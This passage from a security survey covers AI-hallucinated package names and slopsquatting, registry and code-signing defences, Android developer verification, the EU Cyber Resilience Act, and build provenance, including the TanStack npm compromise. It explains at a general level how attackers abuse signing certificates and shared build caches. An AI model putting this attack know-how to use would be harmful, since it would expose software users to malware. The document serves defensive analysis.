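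These rates depend heavily on what the models are asked to do. Churilov's models invented 2% to 3% of packages when answering Stack Overflow questions and around 5% when answering the AI-written requests. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) ran six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a test of realistic Python programming, and found a rate near zero. Inventions appeared when it added a stress test in which some requests told the model to use a library with a made-up name. The near-zero rate in 1,134 samples is reassuring for everyday work with well-known libraries. But even no errors in that many samples would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 380, which would produce many errors across millions of programmers.

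Measured rates also depend on the method. Spracklen and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented 4% of packages, whereas an earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado had put the rate at 22%. They measured 13.6% for DeepSeek's smallest coding model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports 39% for what appears to be the same model. Part of the difference comes from adding Ruby and Rust, but the rate was at least 30% in Python and JavaScript too. I would not put much weight on small differences between studies. Small open models do seem to invent more names than large ones. In the same paper, moving to a larger model in the same family cut the rate by 16 to 21 percentage points.

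Churilov tested models that answered from memory. He excluded agents that can look things up, and says retrieval could eliminate the problem for them. An agent with web access can discover that a package doesn't exist. But it may also find pages where other people or models have repeated the invented name, and once somebody has registered that name, the agent gets no warning.

### Who has registered invented names

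The best-known registrations were researchers' tests. Lanyado noticed that models recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli and published a harmless package under that name. Aikido, a security company, says the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months and that Alibaba had copied its install command into the readme of a public repository.

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered react-codeshift, an npm package name invented by AI, before an attacker could. His *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a single upload of 47 AI-generated "skills", files of instructions for AI agents. People copied these files, apparently without checking the name, and it spread to 237 repositories. Eriksen says new npm packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none after that, but this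 one kept getting one to four a day. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions. That seems plausible, but he infers it from the pattern of 12 downloads over five days.

There are fewer malicious cases, and the evidence about them is weaker. Churilov's evidence is the clearest, because he recorded the models' output before anyone registered the names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and one of those was openly a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may include both harmful packages and ordinary projects. He also does not know whether the person who registered the malicious package got its name from a model or thought of it independently.

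His list of shared names was public by accident from 30 April, which let him test whether publishing such lists encourages attackers. By November, none of the 87 published names in his main comparison had been registered, compared with two of 101 similar unpublished names. This doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe, because the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect and the list's archive had only 20 downloads.

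Other reports say attackers have deliberately used invented names. A libretechni.ca repost of findings by the security company Koi says that PhantomRaven, an npm campaign from autumn 2025, exploited such names. OpenSourceMalware gives the npm package Events Channel, with 168,000 downloads, as another example. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* also lists a malicious package called unused-imports, but describes it as bait for people looking for eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a mistake a person could easily make without an AI model.

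Models also recommend package names that attackers have already used. Churilov found at least 23 names in the models' answers that had hosted malware before he ran his tests. The models may have picked up these names from old web pages.

Slopsquatting has therefore advanced since early 2025, when TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* reported no confirmed cases, despite its headline. The 104 shared names are alarming because one malicious registration could reach users of several companies' models at once, but that scenario is still hypothetical.

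### Why a similarity filter misses most invented names

An invented name usually isn't a misspelling of a real one. For example, react-codeshift looks like a blend of two real packages, react-codemod and jscodeshift, but it is five single-character edits away from the first and six from the second. A filter that flags names within two edits of a real package would have let it through.

Spracklen and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each of 76,489 invented Python package names into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were within two edits, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more. The usual filter, which flags names within two edits of a real package, would therefore miss about 87% of them.

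The invented names that Churilov's five models share are closer to real ones, and 54 of the 104 are a single edit from a registered package. A registry that refused every name this close to an existing one would block about half of these inventions, but it would also turn away many honest programmers. Churilov measured the distance to any package, however obscure, and near neighbours are easy to find among about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. He notes that 81 of the 104 are within two edits, but that this is not very informative.

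### Defences and what they cost

AI developers can try to stop models from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers containing only real packages, which cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of problems it solved in a standard programming test also fell, from 51% to 25%. *PackMonitor* (2026) avoids retraining by preventing the model, as it writes, from producing a name that isn't on a list of real packages. The list has to be trustworthy, because once an attacker registers an invented name, the package is real and will pass any check that only tests whether it exists.

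**Reserved names.** A registry can block anyone from registering a particular name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spellings as equivalent, such as my-package and my_package. When Churilov sent PyPI his original list of more than 100 shared Python names, its security team found that these rules left 41 open to registration. Blocking those 41 would take little work and could do a disproportionate amount of good, since a few names account for so many of the inventions. Blocking all 205,474 names from the 2024 study would rule out many good names for future packages, and new models will invent different ones.

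Removing a malicious package does not always stop attackers from reusing its name. CloudSEK reports that npm took down nine of the first ten packages in the T-Bank campaign on 1 August, and that three of those names carried malware again by 3 August. npm can prevent this by putting a placeholder on a name, as it had done for 13 of the names in Churilov's data. But placeholders only protect names that somebody has already reported. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* found that the attackers in the same campaign used throwaway accounts with a few packages each and had already begun changing their naming pattern.

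**Similarity checks at registration.** npm tightened its naming rules in December 2017, a few months after malware appeared under the name crossenv, which differs from the popular package cross-env only by a hyphen. Rules about punctuation are easy to enforce and rarely cause harm, but they address only a small part of the problem. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Typosquatting* that existing tools missed the large majority of the confusable pairs that their own method identified.

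Broader checks need more information than the package name. *ConfuGuard* (2025) compares the meaning of names as well as their spelling, then uses details about the packages to rule out harmless ones. This reduced its false-positive rate from 80% to 28%, but takes about 14 seconds per check. It contributed to 301 confirmed detections in three months at a company that uses it. A 28% false-positive rate is low enough to help human analysts decide what to look at first, but too high for a registry to reject packages automatically.

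**Namespaces.** A namespace, which npm calls a scope, is a prefix that belongs to one account, such as "@acme" in "@acme/payments". Only the owner can publish under the prefix, so a programmer who misspells "payments" gets an error instead of a stranger's code. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, says that Tschacher's thesis praised Packagist, the PHP registry, for working this way. Namespaces also stop some slopsquatting. Four of the 16 npm names that every model in Churilov's study invented begin with a prefix that belongs to the Ember project, so no outsider can register them.

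A prefix protects users only if they enter it correctly and the right people own it. A company that uses "@acme" on its private registry but never claims it on npm lets someone else register it there. Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious npm packages whose publisher had registered prefixes that matched companies' internal ones. PyPI has no such prefixes, and on npm, popular packages like Express still have unprefixed names that millions of projects refer to. Moving these packages to prefixed names would break those projects unless both names kept working for years.

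**Private-registry settings.** Dependency confusion has the most complete remedy, because the company can tell its package manager where each internal package must come from. In pip, this can mean naming the private registry as the only source instead of adding it alongside the public one. The private registry then has to supply copies of the public packages too, and somebody has to maintain it. According to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, companies affected in 2021 had to make repairs separately for each repository or build. A single laptop or build script that still has the old setting leaves the company exposed. Build provenance can add a second check by showing that a package did not come from the company's own source code.

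These settings don't protect a programmer who requests the wrong package from a public registry. The SLSA project (2024) says that preventing typosquatting mostly requires a person to step in when a developer adds a new dependency. The developer could check how many people use the package and confirm that it is the intended one. The project also says this approach doesn't scale, because people get tired, hurry and misread things.

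## Code signing and the identity of the developer

Unlike npm and PyPI, Windows and macOS check for evidence of who published a program. When a user opens a download, they look for a digital signature and a certificate that names the signer. Android also requires a signature but has never required the signer's name, which Google is now changing. A signature protects well against someone who tampers with a program on its way to the user, but much less against someone who signs a clone with their own key.

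### Signing a release and checking it

Suppose a company called Acme sells a Windows program. It generates a key pair and applies to a certificate authority (CA), a company such as DigiCert or GlobalSign that Microsoft trusts to verify software publishers' identities. The CA checks that Acme is a registered business and that the applicant represents it. The CA then issues a certificate containing Acme's name, Acme's public key and an expiry date, and signs it with the CA's own key. Since June 2023, industry rules have required Acme to keep its private key on hardware that prevents the key from being copied off it.

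For each release, Acme computes the installer's hash and signs it. A timestamp authority then adds the current time and signs the result. The signature, the certificate and the timestamp travel with the installer.

The user's computer then makes five checks:

1. It computes the installer's hash and compares it with the signed one.
2. It uses the public key in the certificate to check that Acme's private key made the signature.
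3. It follows the certificate back to its issuer, and from there to a root certificate that comes with Windows.
4. It checks that Acme signed the file while the certificate was valid.
5. It checks whether the CA has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it early.

The timestamp in the fourth step lets a signature made before the certificate expired stay valid for years, whether the program is legitimate or malware. Without it, every old release would lose its valid signature on the day the certificate expired.

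Revocation is meant to invalidate the malware's signatures, but the CA has to choose the date from which it takes effect, and Windows still accepts signatures timestamped before that date. If a thief starts using Acme's key in March and the CA dates the revocation from May, malware signed in those two months remains validly signed. If the CA picks January instead, Acme's genuine releases from January onwards stop working. CAs are also slow to act. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that CAs took more than five months on average to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it had appeared.

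The first check also has a gap, because a Windows installer can carry some data that the signed hash doesn't cover. A few developers use this space for settings. ConnectWise, which makes the remote-support program ScreenConnect, did so until June 2025, when it had to replace its certificates. Attackers had been turning genuine copies into spying tools by changing these settings, which left ConnectWise's signature intact. So changing a program doesn't always break its signature, although the exceptions depend on the developer having left something important outside the signed part.

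### Windows, macOS and Android compared

| | Windows | macOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the certificate | A CA | Apple | The developer |
| Who checks the developer's identity | The CA | Apple | Nobody, until Google's new rule |
| Malware scan required before release outside a store | No | Yes | No |
| Typical or maximum certificate lifetime | 460 days at most | Five years | 25 years or more |
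| Who can revoke the certificate | The CA | Apple | Nobody |

The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and software companies agree on common rules, cut the maximum lifetime of new code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days on 1 March 2026. Microsoft's cloud signing service issues certificates that last only three days. A short lifetime gives someone who steals a signing key less time to sign new files, but it doesn't affect files they have already signed and timestamped, so revocation still matters. Short-lived certificates also make revocation less disruptive, because revoking one affects only a few days of legitimate releases.

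Apple itself issues certificates to members of its paid developer programme. Developers who distribute Mac programs outside the App Store must also submit each one for notarisation, an automated scan for malware and signing errors. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, and macOS looks for that ticket when the user first opens the program. Notarisation involves no human review, and Apple doesn't check whether the program imitates somebody else's. Apple can later revoke the ticket, the certificate or both.

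On Android, developers create their own certificates and can put any name in them, so the name doesn't prove who they are. The phone checks only that an update carries the same certificate as the installed version, which shows that both came from the same party. No outside authority issued the certificate, so none can revoke it, although Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, can still block a particular app.

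### A clone with a valid signature of its own

In June 2025 the network security company SonicWall warned customers about a modified copy of NetExtender, its program for connecting to an employer's network. Impostors had altered the program to send them users' log-in details and offered it on a website that resembled SonicWall's. The changes invalidated SonicWall's signature, so the impostors signed the installer with a certificate in the name of Citylight Media Private Limited.

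The installer would have passed all five checks, even though the user was wrong to believe that SonicWall had signed it. The hash matched because the impostors signed the installer after altering it, and the signature matched the public key in Citylight's certificate. A recognised CA had issued that certificate, it was in date, and the CA had no reason to revoke it until somebody reported it.

Windows shows the signer's name, and an alert user might have wondered what a media company had to do with it. But honest developers often sign under a legal name their customers have never heard, so an unfamiliar name isn't much of a warning. A familiar name can also belong to a different company. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a website certificate in that name after the strictest identity check then available. The payments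 company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and companies in different states can share a name, so the CA had done its job correctly.

A rewritten NetExtender would have passed just as the modified one did. Comparing the actual signer with the expected signer would have caught either. Some companies do this by letting staff run only programs from approved publishers. Home users would have to know SonicWall's legal name in advance and remember to check the signer. SonicWall and Microsoft got the websites taken down and the certificate revoked, which protected later visitors.

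### Where the certificates come from

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) investigated how criminals obtain valid signatures by examining 325 signed samples of Windows malware. Of these, 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones. Malformed signatures should not help malware avoid detection, but at least 34 antivirus products failed to check signatures properly. The valid signatures came from 111 certificates. Most belonged to legitimate developers whose keys had been stolen, and a smaller group had been issued to people posing as real companies. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 by the time of the study. The sample was small and can't be used to estimate what share of all malware is signed.

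In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) followed four leading sellers of code-signing certificates on underground markets and compared what they sold with recently signed malware. They concluded that by 2017 buying a certificate had become more common than stealing one or applying for one directly. Buyers increasingly wanted to get past SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about unfamiliar downloads. Keeping private keys on secure hardware is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped this trade, because the sellers dealt in fresh certificates that CAs had issued to order.

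Cases from 2025 and 2026 look more like the second study than the first. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 certificates used by a criminal group it calls Vanilla Tempest. The group had signed fake Microsoft Teams installers that opened a back door on the victim's computer and in some cases led to ransomware. The certificates came from Microsoft's own signing service and three commercial CAs. The group probably had fewer than 200 false identities, because certificates from Microsoft's service last three days and a single customer goes through many of them.

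Some publishers of malicious software keep obtaining signing certificates for years. The security company Expel traced a family of unwanted programs, including a PDF editor called AppSuite, to developers who had used at least 26 code-signing certificates over seven years. The certificates named companies in countries such as Panama and Malaysia, and when one was revoked, the developers had others. In September 2025, Trend Micro described a related pattern, which it called EvilAI, in which working applications, apparently with AI-generated code, were signed in the names of newly registered companies. The programs worked as advertised while installing malware in the background. This approach becomes easier as software takes less effort to produce, because a useful program gives a new company something plausible to sign.

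Apple's extra scan has also missed malware. In December 2025 the security company Jamf found a version of MacSync, a program that steals passwords and other data, in an installer that Apple had notarised and linked to a registered developer. The installer contained little suspicious code because it downloaded the harmful part after the user opened it. Apple revoked the developer's certificate after Jamf reported it.

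Attackers can still steal a developer's signing key and use it to sign software in the developer's name. In April 2026 OpenAI replaced the certificate for its Mac applications after a malicious version of the npm package Axios ran in the workflow that signed them. OpenAI thought the key had probably not leaked but treated it as compromised, and told users to update before the old certificate stopped working.

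### Android developer verification

Android's signing keys are anonymous, and Google plans to link them to a named person or company. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced the plan in August 2025. The plan requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register every app, including apps they distribute outside Google's store.

Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* describes how a developer registers an app by entering its internal identifier and the fingerprint of its signing certificate. If the identifier is already in use, the developer also signs a file with the matching private key to prove ownership. Google then has a record linking the identifier and the key to a verified identity. Organisations need a number from a commercial business register and a verified website, according to Google's *Elevating Android security to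 keep it open and safe*. An ordinary account requires government identification and a $25 fee, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), citing Ars Technica.

A Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered the app. It runs on certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, an app store for free and open-source software, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

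There are several ways around registration:

- Students and hobbyists can open a free account without government ID and share apps with a limited number of devices. Google first set the limit at 20 and has raised it to 50.
- Programmers can still install unregistered apps from a computer with adb, Android's standard developer tool.
- Employers can install unregistered apps on phones they manage, according to Forsythe (2025), in *Let's talk security*.
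- Anyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, explains that the user switches on a developer option, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. After that they can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely.

### What has taken effect so far

The requirement started on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had first announced that it would cover any app installed on a certified device in those countries, but in June Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, announced that Google would begin with apps from seven stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion.

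Sideloading (installing an app from outside a store) therefore isn't yet subject to the rule, even in the first four countries. Google will begin extending verification to every country in January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and expanding to all sources over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

Google says that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, so most users will notice nothing. A few very popular apps dominate any count of installs, so the figure doesn't show how many apps or developers are still outside the system. It is also weak evidence that developers approve, because Google automatically registered about 99% of the apps on its own store.

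### Google's case for verification

Frey first argues that criminals hide behind anonymity to impersonate known developers, using their branding to publish convincing fake apps. When Google takes a fake down, the criminals publish another. If every app needs a verified identity behind it, Google can block the person as well as the app, and they need a new identity to try again.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a scam in Southeast Asia in which a caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger, then talks them through installing a "verification app" and ignoring the phone's warnings. The app then reads the security codes that the real bank sends. Warnings don't help much, because the caller has an answer to each one. A 24-hour wait might help, since it gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody. But the scam depends on sideloading, so the part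 of the rule now in force doesn't cover it, even though Google uses this scam to justify the rule.

Frey wrote that sideloaded sources on the internet carried over 50 times more malware than Google Play, and in March 2026 Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Google published no method with either number. Even if both are right, they can't show how much of the difference comes from identity checks. Google Play verifies its developers, but it also scans and reviews their apps, and people who want to avoid review have an obvious reason to distribute elsewhere.

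Frey explains the scheme's limits by comparing it to an airport ID check, which confirms who the traveller is but leaves bag screening to a separate team. A verified developer can still publish malware, or a clone under a new identifier. Forsythe's claim that verification ensures an app is "truly from the developer it claims to be published from" is therefore too strong, because users would also need to find out who the verified developer is and know who it should be, as in the NetExtender case.

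CAs have checked identities for Windows certificates for many years, and criminals responded by stealing identities, registering companies and buying certificates from people who had done both. Google's checks may draw the same response, but Google has some advantages over the CAs. It sees every registration in one place and can block all of a developer's apps at once. A real identity also costs something, and that cost matters more as software gets cheaper. When an attempt at rebuilding a program costs a few dollars, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 in May, the $25 fee and the identity documents may well be the most expensive part of a fake app. Verification will probably slow repeat offenders who work in bulk, but it is unlikely to stop a group that can earn thousands from each victim. Google has so far published figures on registrations, but there are none on whether fraud has fallen in the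 four countries.

### Objections from F-Droid and others

In an open letter dated 24 February 2026, signatories including F-Droid, the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and Proton ask Google to withdraw the requirement. Nextcloud (2026) reproduces the letter in full. It had 56 signatories from 19 countries when It's FOSS published *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*.

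The letter's main complaint is that developers who have nothing to do with Google's store would need Google's permission to reach users. Google could then disable any app on nearly every Android phone, and the letter expresses doubt that developers would get a fair appeal. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, points out that Google announced the plan while fighting a court order, in a case brought by Epic Games, that would make it stop penalising developers who use rival stores. Google would also learn from registrations which apps its competitors are working on.

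Google replies that verified developers can distribute their apps however they like, and that it doesn't review what the apps contain. This addresses concerns about what the rule does today, but not about what Google could do with it later or what a government could order Google to do. Holwerda (2026), in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification*, quotes a fair summary from LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services: "real fraud is a problem", and restricting developers is a convenient side effect of this solution.

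Some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous. CommonsWare's *Uncomfortable Questions About Android Developer Verification* (2025) asks what would happen to somebody who wrote an Android equivalent of ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents. ICEBlock's developer became a public target. The open letter raises the same concern about people who work on internet freedom in countries that criminalize it. Google's hobbyist accounts require only an email address, but they limit an app to 50 devices, which is of little use to a protest movement. The advanced flow allows wider distribution, but every user must wait a day and click through warnings. I find the need for anonymity the strongest objection, because the people it concerns are few, at real risk and poorly served by every exemption.

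A company can easily manage the one-off $25 fee and the time required, which Google estimates at under ten minutes per app. The letter focuses more on volunteers, people in sanctioned countries who may be unable to register at all, and humanitarian groups that need to release software quickly. Google has partly addressed these concerns by dropping the fee and the ID check for small accounts.

F-Droid, an open-source app store, distributes apps written by other people, some of whom may never register with Google. In September 2025, F-Droid said that it couldn't force them to register, and that it couldn't register their apps' identifiers itself without in effect taking over exclusive rights to distribute the apps. It concluded that Google's registration rule would end the project as it then existed. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that an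 F-Droid board member called registration a "choke point".

Google has since published a guide to registering apps that appear in open-source stores. The guide helps only if the original author is willing to register, which rules out abandoned apps and authors who refuse on principle. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid announced version 2.0, its biggest update in ten years, in September 2026. F-Droid's prediction remains untested because the rule won't apply to its apps until 2027.

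People can use the advanced flow to install apps from unregistered developers. The campaign Keep Android Open says the flow is no solution, and it exaggerates when it says Google will block all such apps. Its better point is that Google delivers the flow through its own services instead of the operating system, so Google could restrict or remove it later without anyone's approval. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called the flow overkill or said it made Android less open. Those readers are enthusiasts, though, and the flow is meant to protect people who don't follow Android news.

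The open letter argues that existing safeguards are enough, including signing certificates, which it says "establish software provenance". On Android they establish much less than that, and a self-made certificate does not protect a person installing a fake banking app for the first time. Other safeguards on the list, such as limits on what an app can access, are more relevant. Whether they are enough depends on how much fraud gets past them, and neither side has published good figures on that.

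### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU addresses developer identity through product law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Each product must have a manufacturer, defined as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The manufacturer must give users its name, contact details, and a single point of contact for reporting security flaws.

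Whoever is named as the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable flaws and take care when using third-party components, including open-source ones. The manufacturer must also keep a list of components that covers at least the direct dependencies, and provide free security updates for at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

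The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the duty to name the manufacturer |

Since September, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, the most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

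Under the Act, an importer or distributor that sells someone else's product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and so does anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially. A developer who has an AI model rebuild a rival's application and sells it in the EU must therefore, in most cases, provide updates for at least five years. These rules don't apply to people who share open-source software without making money from it. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

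This narrows the dispute over anonymity a little. Anyone who sells apps in the EU will soon have to give customers a name anyway, so they lose less anonymity when Google demands one. Developers who give their apps away have the most to lose, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to them.

The Act offers weak protection against impostors at the moment of installation. Most manufacturers assess their own products and write their own declarations, and nobody verifies the name before the product goes on sale. An impostor can copy the real manufacturer's name and address along with everything else. National authorities can order a product off the market once they learn about it, and can hold importers and distributors responsible for failing to check the paperwork. But a criminal who distributes a fake installer from a lookalike website has no importer, and may disappear before an authority starts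 investigating.

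## Build provenance and the attacks that passed its checks

A signing certificate names a company or a person. People who install open-source packages often care more about the source code, because that is what other programmers have read and tested. A maintainer can sign any file, so the signature doesn't connect the file to the public code. Build provenance makes that connection, but during 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of genuine npm packages, and those versions had valid provenance.

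### What the record contains and how a workflow signs it

A provenance record for an npm package gives the package's hash, the repository and commit the build started from, the workflow file that ran, and the system that ran it. It also gives the branch (a separate line of changes within a repository) or the tag (a label on one commit, often marking a release). For example, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows a certificate for undici, a JavaScript networking library, that names the nodejs/undici repository, the workflow file release.yml and the main branch.

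npm and PyPI both rely on Sigstore, an open-source signing service that spares projects from guarding a permanent key. A release on GitHub goes through these steps:

1. GitHub starts the workflow and gives it an identity token, a short statement signed by GitHub that names the repository, workflow file and branch.
2. The workflow generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
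3. The authority checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs the provenance record with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public transparency log, which also shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

Unlike Windows certificates, Sigstore's are free, and the authority checks only that the request came from the workflow it names. Anyone with a GitHub account can get one for their own repository.

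Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token to decide who may upload a release. The registry accepts a package only if the token's details match what the maintainer has configured (Braden, 2026, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*). npm then exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

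Registries have adopted provenance and trusted publishing only recently. npm introduced provenance in 2023 and PyPI added its own attestations in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025, as GitHub announced in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Braden proposed adding it to Swift's package manager only on 30 November 2026. Since September, an npm package can also have several trusted publishers, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A project can use this to separate stable releases from trial versions, although each extra configuration adds another way to publish a release.

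The workflow uses the same identity token to authorise the upload and to obtain the certificate for the provenance. Anyone who gains control of the workflow can therefore publish a release with a valid provenance record.

### How the log proves that it contains an entry

A transparency log uses a Merkle tree so that people can verify that the log contains a particular entry without downloading all of it.

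Suppose a log has eight entries. The log's operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the step gives two hashes and then one, called the root, which the operator signs.

To prove that the log contains entry 3, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 (the hash of the first pair) and h5678 (the hash covering the last four entries). The user computes h3 from the entry itself and then works upwards:

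h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake the proof, someone would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which isn't practical.

Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so a log with n entries has about log2(n) levels, and the proof needs one hash per level. That is 10 hashes for a thousand entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes.

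An operator could still show different trees to different people or drop an old entry. Outside monitors can catch this by comparing the signed roots they receive and by asking for a similar short proof that each new tree contains the old one.

A public log entry may still describe a malicious release. The log helps mainly with detection. Maintainers can watch it for releases they didn't make, and investigators can consult it after the registry has deleted a package.

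### SLSA's build levels and Source Track

Provenance is only as reliable as the system that writes it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well source and build records resist tampering. It has three build levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
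| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Someone forging or changing the record after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | One build tampering with another or forging its own record |

According to the SLSA project, users have to trust every developer who can influence a Level 2 build, but at Level 3 they trust the build platform. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. They may be more careful than the average project, but they are also a more attractive target for attackers.

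A Level 3 platform will build malicious source code the same way it builds any other code. SLSA's Source Track, part of version 1.2 of the standard, therefore covers what happens before the build. It records how each commit was made, including whether the branch had protection rules, whether the required reviews took place and who was involved. A company can then refuse any package whose source wasn't reviewed.

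### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware was a worm that used stolen credentials to infect other people's packages, and it reached more than 170 in all.

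The attack also got into companies that use the packages. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says the attack hit the company the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

The malicious packages' provenance named TanStack's own repository, its release workflow and its main branch. All of this was correct, because the attackers had got their code to run inside the real workflow. SLSA lists three isolation requirements that the build platform failed to meet:

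- A build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The TanStack release build exposed the identity token it used for signing.
- A build must not be able to affect the environment of a later build. Here the attackers' code carried over through the shared cache.

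Several reports described the packages as having valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. SLSA says a Level 3 build platform would have blocked this route.

That is close to true by definition, since Level 3 forbids the kind of sharing that the attackers exploited. But the mistaken reports suggest that even specialists can't easily tell whether a given platform meets the requirement. By its own account, SLSA also doesn't cover the mistake that started the attack, a workflow setting that let an outsider's code run with the project's privileges. Attackers can exploit the same mistake in other ways, for example to steal publishing credentials.

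Users who compared the repository, workflow and branch with the ones they expected would have found nothing wrong. One clue was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages had failed, but the usual tools for checking SLSA records don't check whether a run succeeded. According to the SLSA project, an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, though an attacker who knew about the alert could presumably let the run finish normally.

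### Reproducible builds and independent rebuilders

Rebuilding a package from its source would also have exposed the TanStack attack. Independent rebuilders do this on their own machines, which don't share a cache with the original build. The attackers added their malware during the build, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the published package.

This works well only if honest builds come out the same. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, point out that an outsider also has to find out which ones the publisher used. They call a package verifiable if an outsider can work this out from public information and rebuild an equivalent copy.

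The researchers tested this on 34,005 packages from four registries. Their software looked for the right commit, rebuilt the package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published file. It counted the two as matching even if they differed in details that don't affect what the program does, such as timestamps and documentation. These are the results for packages without provenance:

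| Registry | Rebuild finished | Matched, out of finished rebuilds | Matched, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column, the product of the other two, still makes the registries look better than they are because Solarin and colleagues left out packages with no link to a public repository. These make up between 15% and 42% of packages, depending on the registry.

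Packages with provenance matched much more often. On npm, 53% of attempts produced a match, about twice the rate for packages without it. But when the researchers hid the provenance records and let their software guess the commit, the rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. On PyPI, where the records helped most, it fell by 3.6 points. So most of the difference comes from release processes, which tend to be tidier in projects that publish provenance.

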